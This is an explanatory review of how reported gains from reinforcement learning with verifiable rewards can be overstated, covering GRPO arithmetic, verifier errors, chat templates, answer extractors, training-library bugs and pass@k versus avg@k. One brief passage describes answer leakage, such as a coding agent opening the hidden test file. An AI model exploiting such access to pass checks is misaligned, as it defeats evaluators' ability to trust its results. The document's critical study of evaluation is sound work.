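# Measurement gaps and contamination in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: how reported gains can overstate real improvement

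## How a verifiable-reward gain is produced and measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to make right attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released models. Developers had usually scored responses with a second neural network trained on human preferences; the Tulu 3 team replaced that network with a fixed checking function. DeepSeek-AI then made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described a model whose accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RLVR.

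A rise of this kind is the usual evidence that RLVR works. The reported gain is the published score after training minus the published score of the starting model, and researchers disagree about how much of it to believe. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR is effective, but that many headline gains are partly due to unequal sampling, fewer refusals to answer, and test problems the model had already seen.

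### One training step

Training starts with an existing model, either a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or one already trained further to follow instructions or write out long reasoning. At each step, the model writes several responses to a problem for which the trainers have a reference answer or a set of tests. The responses differ because the software samples each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to the probabilities the model assigns.

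A program called the verifier then scores each response. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer, often from a marked box, and compares it with the reference answer. For code, it runs the submitted program against unit tests, and for formal proofs, it runs a proof checker. In the simplest setup, the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

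The most common way of turning these rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm it was meant to simplify trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of responses instead. Each response *i* receives an advantage:

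A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The update makes every token of the correct responses somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less probable. A good step and a mistake in the same response get the same advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move probabilities far in a single update, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI used this method with 16 responses to each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, a total of more than five million scored responses.

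If all eight responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of verifier errors. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If only one of the eight responses is correct, however, its advantage is +2.65, about twice what a correct response earns when three are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

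This arithmetic assumes that the verifier is correct. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects, as when a string comparison fails to match "0.5" with "1/2". If the group above included one false positive, four of the eight responses would earn a reward, and each would get an advantage of +1.00. The wrong response's advantage would rise from −0.77 to +1.00, so the update would make that response more likely instead of less likely. The same errors occur in the program that scores the final test, which is called the grader even when it is the same software as the verifier, but there they change only the published number and not what the model learns.

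### Tests and scores

Most RLVR papers use the same few public tests. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the sizes of several of them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of LiveCodeBench version 5.

| Test | Content | Problems | Value of one problem (percentage points) |
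|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics of mixed difficulty | 500 | 0.2 |
| AIME (one year) | Harder contest mathematics | 30 | 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | Contest mathematics | 40 | 2.5 |
| Minerva Math | University-level quantitative problems | 272 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench (English, text-only mathematics) | Olympiad problems | 674 | 0.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 0.6 |
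| LiveCodeBench v5 | Recent programming-contest problems | 279 | 0.4 |

AIME is popular partly because its answers are easy to check. Each is an integer from 000 to 999 (*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). Tests with the same name can contain different problems. The "AMC" set in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) has 83 problems from two years of the contest, rather than 40 from one. Yue and colleagues date version 5 of LiveCodeBench from August 2024 to January 2025, while *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) gives an end date of February for the same version.

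A score also depends on how many responses the evaluators draw and how they combine them. Treat the problem with eight responses, three of them correct, as a test of its own:

- pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response. One draw gives either 0% or 100%; over many draws it averages 37.5%.
- avg@8 is the mean accuracy of the eight responses, 37.5%.
- pass@8 is the share of problems that at least one of the eight responses solves, here 100%.
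- maj@8 is the accuracy of the most frequent answer. If the five wrong responses give five different answers, the correct one wins and the score is 100%. If four of them agree on the same wrong number, it is 0%.

Pass@1 and avg@k estimate the same quantity, but avg@k is less noisy, so papers often report an average as pass@1. The AIME figures labelled pass@1 in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, are means over 64 responses per problem. Pass@k is a different quantity, which evaluators usually estimate from more than k responses using a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports 82.29% avg@16 and 93.33% pass@16 for the same model on problems from the HMMT, another mathematics contest, and warns against conflating the two.

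The size of a measured gain depends on which score is used. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning on AIME 2024, with 16 responses to each problem. Pass@1 nearly doubled, from 12.50% to 23.13%, and maj@16 rose from 16.67% to 26.67%, but pass@16 rose only from 36.67% to 40.00%, a difference of one problem.

### The gain as a difference between two measurements

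Every published score is a measurement, and it depends on the model, the evaluation settings, the problems and the grader. Let T be the accuracy that the model would show under fixed settings, on unseen problems of the same kind, with a grader that made no mistakes. The published score is T plus some error e, and so

reported gain = (T_after − T_before) + (e_after − e_before)

The measured gain is the real improvement plus the difference between the errors in the two models' scores. If the errors are equal, they cancel, and the gain is right even though both scores are wrong. But an error that raises only the trained model's score by ten points adds ten points to the gain.

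Evaluation settings are the easiest thing to mismatch between the starting model's score and the trained model's. They include the prompt, the temperature (how randomly each token is chosen) and the sampling budget (the number of responses and the token limit allowed per problem). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tabulated the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of some twenty models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of responses behind each average from 1 to 64. A paper that copies its starting model's score from another publication may therefore compute its gain from scores measured under different settings.

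The scoring method can likewise change between the starting and final scores. DeepSeek-AI's model started at 15.6% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and reached 77.9% by the same measure, a gain of 62.3 points. Its final score by majority vote was 86.7%. Subtracting the pass@1 starting score from that would give a gain of 71.1 points, but the additional 8.8 points would come from the change in scoring method rather than from training.

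Contamination is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in any data on which the model trained. Developers try to filter it out. DeepSeek-AI removed every text that shared ten consecutive tokens with an evaluation question or reference solution, including about six million mathematics texts, but acknowledged that the filter cannot catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may be affected. Contamination that enters during post-training raises only the score after RLVR. Contamination of the starting model can affect the scores both before and after RLVR, and it cancels only if RLVR does not change how the model uses its memorised answers, which cannot be assumed.

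Answer leakage is a separate fault in which the model can access the answer or the hidden tests while attempting the task, as when a coding agent can open the test file. Unlike contamination, it happens during the attempt rather than before it, so a model with clean training data can still benefit from a leak.

Grader errors cancel less completely than the two-bracket formula implies, because they usually act as rates. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, a true accuracy of T is measured on average as ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)T, a relation that Gupta and Joshi give for rewards in training. If the rates are the same for both scores, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). For example, if a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a true rise from 40% to 60% is measured as a rise from 36% to 54%, which is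 18 points instead of 20.

A model's score can rise without any improvement in its mathematics if the grader wrongly rejects fewer of its answers after training. Suppose the starting model often puts its answer in an unexpected format, so that the grader rejects 30% of its right answers, and that after training the grader rejects only 5%. If both models solve 40% of the problems, their scores are 28% and 38%, a ten-point gain that comes entirely from formatting. A user may value better formatting, but readers take a rise in AIME accuracy to mean better mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly changed formatting, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, much smaller than the formatting effect.

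### Three questions behind one score

If the settings, problems and grader all match, the gain is real, but the kind of gain is still unclear. Readers tend to confuse three questions: whether the score rose, whether the model became more reliable at what it could already do, and whether it can now solve problems it could not solve before. A model that solved a problem in three of eight attempts before training and seven of eight afterwards has become more reliable. Solving a problem in one of eight attempts after failing it a thousand times before training looks like a new ability. Both changes raise pass@1, but the first raises it far more.

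Repeated sampling can distinguish new problem-solving ability from more reliable use of existing ability. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays close to the base model's or falls below it, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If previously unsolved problems become solvable under the same large sampling budget, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

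*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both outcomes for one pair of models. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 15.66% to 33.45%, but with 1,024 responses per problem the base model solved 90.00% and the trained model 83.33%. On AIME 2025, pass@1 doubled from 12.01% to 24.03%, and the trained model was still ahead at 1,024 responses, 83.33% to 76.67%. Reliability clearly improved in both years. The evidence on new abilities is much weaker, because each gap at 1,024 responses is only two problems out of thirty, and the two gaps favor different models. More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning, as Yue and colleagues caution.

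Smaller tests have tended to suggest that RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. *DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* took 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose its most probable token. The untrained model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. These problems are easy by current standards, and whether RLVR can add abilities on harder ones remains contested.

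These distinctions matter when choosing a training method. If a new algorithm's advantage comes from a longer token limit or a more favorable answer format, other laboratories that adopt it will pay for the training without getting a better model. Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that unsound evaluations also skew later research priorities.

Forecasts also depend on whether RLVR only makes a model more reliable or adds abilities. If it only improves reliability, the share of problems that the starting model solves at least once in many attempts is roughly a ceiling on the trained model's single-attempt accuracy, and progress should slow as accuracy nears it. There is no such ceiling if RLVR adds abilities. Even with the ceiling, accuracy could still rise a lot. In the AIME 2024 figures above, the ceiling would be 90%, and the trained model's single-response accuracy is 33%. Reliability is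 also no less valuable than new abilities in practice, since a person who asks a question once and has no answer key gets pass@1 accuracy.

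## Starting models scored too low

An error that lowers only the starting model's score inflates the reported gain by the same amount. Such errors are easy to make because RLVR often starts from a base model, which may have had little practice at answering questions in a set format. Evaluation software usually wraps each problem in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template often includes an instruction about how to present the answer. A base model not trained on the template's markers may answer less accurately, or may continue the text without answering. A few solved problems in the prompt (few-shot prompting) would show the model the expected format, but many evaluations leave them out. A short token limit can also cut a response off before it reaches an answer. The answer extractor, the part of the grader that finds the final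 answer, may accept an answer only in one place, such as inside a box or after a set marker.

RLVR removes these handicaps, whatever its other effects, because a response earns a reward only if it finishes within the token limit and puts a correct answer where the verifier searches for it.

### Seven papers and one disputed score

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers with scores for the same models from their developers or from standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below these reference scores. In several, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the untrained model. The essay lists answer formats, answer extraction, temperature, token limits and missing worked examples as likely causes, but the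 three researchers had to guess at the cause in each paper from whatever settings it disclosed.

Their clearest case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported that even random rewards improved mathematics scores. It reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training on mathematical text. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, and two other RL papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%. Random rewards added 21.4 points, bringing the trained model to about 70%. If we keep that final score but use 64.3% as the starting score, the gain is only about 6 points. With the same adjustment, the gain from correct rewards falls from 28.8 points to about 13.5, and the gain from rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, falls from 16.4 points to about 1.

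One reader of the essay found 49% quite believable, since the Qwen developers had reported only 55.4% for this base model with four worked examples. Chandak and his co-authors replied that the developers' figure was for the full MATH test and was not comparable with a score on the 500-problem version. The reader's stronger objection was that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score as well. If it added 15 points to both scores, the gain would still be 21 points. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that the right test would evaluate both models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The two sides ended up agreeing that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, though the claims could still be true. This is a weaker criticism than the essay's first readers might have taken from it.

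On these figures, the gain from random rewards could be about 6 to 21 points, assuming the better evaluation raises the trained model's score by no more than it raises the starting model's. The exact gain depends on how much the change in evaluation settings raises the score of a model that has already learned the format.

### What a chat template costs a base model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested several Qwen models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, always taking the most probable token. The template lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.2% to 50.6% and that of the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions of both models, which had been trained on text in this template, lost only 1.4 and 0.6 points.

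These results support the lower end of the disputed range. Averaged over 16 responses per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.8% with the template, almost the same as the contested figure, and 68.5% without it. If RLVR accustoms a model to the template as instruction tuning does, removing the template would have raised the starting score a lot and the trained score very little. This inference covers only the template, so a longer token limit or a different temperature might still help the trained model.

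Wu and colleagues also repeated the RLVR training and plotted the starting model's score without the template alongside the training curves. Much of the apparent improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it back to the 72.2% it could reach without the template before training. They attribute part of that 72.2% to memorised test problems, which is a separate fault. But the template also lowered accuracy from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench, a newer test on which they found little sign of memorisation. The drop is small, but it suggests that the template does more than block recall.

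An unsuitable template can reduce the starting score to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a problem to Qwen2.5-Math models. The "R1 template", which DeepSeek-AI used for its own model, describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and answer between separate pairs of tags. The Qwen template uses the Qwen chat markers and asks for a boxed answer. The last column of the table is the gain that a paper would report if training raised the smaller model's average on the five tests to 40%.

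| Form of the prompt | 7B model, MATH-500 (%) | 1.5B model, mean of five tests (%) | Gain if training ends at 40% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 7.9 | 32 |
| Qwen template | 50.6 | 24.2 | 16 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 19.7 | 20 |
| No template | 69.0 | 33.1 | 7 |

The 40% figure comes from runs in which Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three versions ended at about that level, but the gain was more than four times as large with the R1 template as with none. They conclude that the template destroys ability that RL then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more cautious about crediting large gains to RL alone. In one run with the Qwen template, training on easy grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests, which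 also suggests that RL drew on existing skill more than it added new knowledge.

A fair starting score requires trying several prompts on the particular model, because leaving out the template does not help every model. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template than without it. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math is unusual because its developers trained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question its most familiar prompt. Worked examples helped on MATH-500 but gave a lower average across five tests than the Qwen template.

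### Learning where to write the answer

A strict extractor can create a larger apparent gain than a template can. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, with 100 steps of RLVR on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The prompt included an instruction to write the final answer after four hash marks, and the extractor accepted an answer only there. Measured this way, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%.

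They then rescored the same responses with a lenient extractor, which took the last number if it found no answer after the hash marks. The starting model now scored about 70.8% and the trained model 75.4%, so the gain fell from 64.3 points to 4.6.

One worked example in the prompt produced much of the same improvement without training, raising the starting model's strict score from 11.1% to 55.5% and reducing the gain from RLVR to 16.8 points. Rewording the instruction instead raised the starting score to 54.4%. When Chang and colleagues changed the reward to require a correct answer but no hash marks, the average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. When both the prompt and the reward required a box instead of hash marks, the gain was only 6.9 points, probably because the model was already familiar with boxes.

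A lenient extractor also makes mistakes, because the last number in a response may not be the answer. Two human annotators therefore judged a sample of the responses. Based on their labels, the estimated improvement in the answers was between 2 and 5 points. The sample was small, so the statistical interval is wide, running from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. This doesn't establish that the answers improved, but it shows that at least 34 points of the 64-point gain came from something other than better answers.

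The effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 77.7% to 91.6% under the strict extractor and did not improve under the lenient one. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model from another developer, gained about 20 points under the strict extractor and about 4 under the lenient one.

Format learning can also make training on mathematics appear to improve a model's performance in other subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released base models with their RL-trained versions on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. On one question about average speed, the base model named option B in a sentence, and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. Across 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the gain was 30.6 points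 with this extractor. On the same responses, it was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which also accepts answers stated in the text. It was 1.0 point with a third extractor, from the public Qwen2.5-Math code, which recognised still more of the base model's answers.

Lyu pooled such comparisons over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with publicly available extractors and 4.0 with his own, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When independent language models read the responses in place of his extractor, the share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the trained models followed that request more often than the base models did.

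These percentages do not apply to published gains in general. Lyu wrote the prompts himself and used some extractors on tests that their developers do not use them for. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that his extractor could read, and the box-only extractors added almost nothing to the gain. The 20-point drop that the template causes in a Qwen base model's MATH-500 score is therefore probably due more to wrong or missing answers than to misplaced ones. Format explained only about 2% (interval −19% to 20%) of the gain of a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with a different recipe. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. With only one such pair, Lyu could not tell whether size, recipe or base model made the difference.

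Chandak and his co-authors argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which can teach the format without training.

### Rival methods with faulty training

Papers that propose a new training method usually compare it with existing methods as well as with the starting model. A badly trained comparison model inflates the new method's advantage. The standard method for reasoning models begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, and continues with RLVR. Several recent papers have reported better results from mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models used for comparison.

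The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A batch of training examples is often too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the software divides it into micro-batches. For each micro-batch, it computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and it adds the gradients together before updating the model. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can move the optimizer, which carries out the update, to the computer's main processor. From September 2024, the code for doing this copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the main processor. The other gradients accumulated on the graphics processor and never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches per update, for example, the model would have learned from only one-eighth of its data, and the software gave no warning.

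The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. SFT should weight every token of the worked solutions equally, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct mean is (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0)/1,000 = 1.1, but averaging the two batch means gives 1.5, because each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

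Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT three times in each configuration and averaged its scores on six tests. With both bugs, the average was 48.3. Fixing only the loss bug raised it to 49.1, fixing only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The mixed-policy methods ran in a different framework, verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug had lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with.

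After the corrections, the standard sequence of SFT followed by RLVR averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the margin was 43.7 to 21.5, although three of the rival scores there came from papers that used a different chat template. SRFT still led on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. The SRFT paper had also weakened its SFT baseline by training it with a larger batch and a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. Better settings reduced SRFT's lead over plain SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1 on the tests in that comparison.

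The case against the published advantage is strong but incomplete. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the exact SFT setup behind two of the five methods. None of the mixed-policy papers included a test of its method on top of a correctly trained SFT model, where it might still help.

Training the same model in independently written software reveals these bugs. The SFT model that Limozin and colleagues trained in verl scored 53.8, close to the 54.0 from the corrected OpenRLHF. A better prompt or extractor would not have revealed the bugs, because the SFT model that scored 48.3 really was worse than it should have been.

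### Testing both models on equal terms

Researchers can guard against low starting scores by tuning the prompt, answer format, temperature and token limit as carefully for the starting model as for the trained one. Using the training prompt for both models can still favour the trained one, because only that model was trained on it. A different prompt can instead put the trained model at a disadvantage. When Chang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answer after hash marks, it did so in 95.5% of responses before RLVR. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs, and a strict extractor would have missed many correct answers. Evaluators should also choose the settings on separate problems, because picking the best of many test scores inflates the result.

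To check the comparison, outsiders need sample-level outputs, meaning the full text of every response behind a score. They can then apply a second extractor to both models' responses without running either model. Lyu also asks papers to name their extractor and to report how often it finds an answer in the starting model's responses. Researchers can measure this rate before they begin RLVR, and a low rate warns them that the starting model's score may be too low.

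Outsiders cannot use saved responses to correct for a bad template or a short token limit, because those settings affect what the model writes. They need the checkpoint, which is the saved parameters of the trained model. With the *Spurious Rewards* checkpoints, Chandak and his co-authors could have run both models under the same settings and found out whether the gain from random rewards was closer to 6 points or 21.

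## Sampling budgets, score definitions and fewer refusals

Comparing two models is unfair if one gets more attempts at each problem, even when the prompts and grader are the same. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the starting model only one attempt or a handful. Part of the difference in scores then comes from the extra attempts, which would have raised the starting model's score too.

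### How extra attempts raise a score

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For problems with p = 0.1, the expected pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 97%. A paper that subtracted the same model's pass@1 of 10% from this score would report an 87-point gain without any training.

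Evaluators do not know p and have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of responses. Putting the observed accuracy into the formula above gives scores that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows. Its own estimator draws n responses, at least k of them, and counts the correct ones, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is the share of sets of k responses with no correct response. With eight responses, three of them correct, there are 28 pairs, and ten contain only wrong responses, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28 ≈ 64%. The simpler formula would give 1 − (5/8)² ≈ 61%. Evaluators compute the estimate for each problem and average the estimates over the test.

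The length of each attempt is also part of the budget. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, generated a median of 16,363 tokens per problem. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the same model after long RLVR training, generated a median of 7,786. A limit of 8,192 tokens would therefore cut off more than half of the starting model's responses but fewer than half of the trained model's. Longer reasoning can also raise a score without any training. Switching on Qwen3-4B's optional "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, raised its AIME 2024 score from 21.88% to 72.40%.

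### Why avg@k, maj@k and pass@k are not interchangeable

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models. Model A solves each problem in half of its attempts. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an avg@k of about 50% for any k, but at k = 8, A's pass@k is 99.6% and B's is still 50%. Under majority vote, B scores 50%, while A scores anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%, depending on how much its wrong answers agree.

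More attempts make avg@k less noisy without changing its expected value. They can only raise the expected pass@k, but they can raise or lower maj@k. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Some papers define the maj@k winner as the most frequent answer, while others require more than half of the votes.

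The scores also correspond to different uses. Avg@k estimates the expected accuracy of a single response. Majority voting needs no answer key but requires generating k responses. Pass@k is achievable in practice only if something can pick out the correct response, such as a proof checker or a reliable set of unit tests.

### Published scores under one standard

Tu and colleagues retested seven published RLVR models to see how much such choices matter. They used avg@32, matched sampling settings, and the same grader and family of prompts throughout, then compared the results with 14 published scores. The published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. On average it was 2.2 points higher, and the median difference was 1.3 points.

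The largest excess was 15.8 points, for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024. But the first version of the Nemotron model scored higher under the standard conditions on four of six tests, by 6.4 points on AMC 2023, 4.3 on OlympiadBench, 0.5 on AIME 2025 and 0.1 on MATH. DAPO-Qwen-32B also scored higher under those conditions, by 1.6 points on AIME 2024, as did Polaris-7B, by 4.6 on AMC 2023. Some of these differences are probably noise, since random seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by three to five points. The comparison shows that scores are sensitive to how models are evaluated, as Tu and colleagues say, but it does not show that publishers consistently inflate them.

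It also doesn't measure gains directly, because all 14 scores belong to trained models. But Tu and colleagues tested the starting models in the same way, so the gains on AIME 2024 can be calculated.

| Trained model | Published score (%) | Standardised score (%) | Starting model, standardised (%) | Standardised gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.70 | 30.94 | 31.15 | −0.2 |
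| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.33 | 31.46 | 31.15 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.10 | 38.54 | 31.15 | 7.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B v1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | 31.15 | 14.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.60 | 66.46 | 53.23 | 13.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.60 | 77.29 | 67.81 | 9.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | 15.62 | 35.9 |

Two of the seven gains disappear, and the other five range from 7 to 36 points. The largest, for DAPO-Qwen-32B, calls for some caution because that model was trained from a base model, and an unsuitable prompt may have lowered the base model's score. The other six models were trained from models that had already learned to write out long reasoning.

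### Starting models catch up at large k

All of these gains are in single-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions by plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, k. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same prompt, temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens for both models in each pair. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar curves.

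Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. These are their pass@k scores in percent:

| Test | Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | Trained | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
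| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

On MATH-500 the gain shrinks from 13.0 points at k = 1 to 0.8 at k = 4, and by k = 16 the base model is ahead. The gain at k = 1 is still real, since the base model needs more than two attempts, and a perfect way of choosing between them, to match a single response from the trained model. But the crossover undermines the inference that a higher pass@1 reflects a new ability. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains all the reasoning the trained model uses. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model assigned high probability to their wording.

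The perplexity evidence is weak. It comes from 16 responses to each of two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so a few unusual steps could go unnoticed in a long, otherwise predictable solution. A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model along the whole curve, so the test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. It detected no such widening in the RLVR models.

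### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

Guessing also raises scores when a model gets many attempts. A program that picked at random from the 1,000 possible AIME answers would score about 64% at pass@1,024. Language models do not guess so evenly, but Dragoi and colleagues saw a similar effect on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in the set when given 8,192 attempts.

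Dragoi and colleagues propose a different score, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 256, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so pass@k depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds. They then tested models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. GRPO raised the share solved in at least 20% of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved in at least 80% from 1.1% to 12.0%.

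Guessing cannot account for the whole crossover, though. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a random program will almost never pass a full set of unit tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, on which its accuracy was below 5%. It had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and to five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case.

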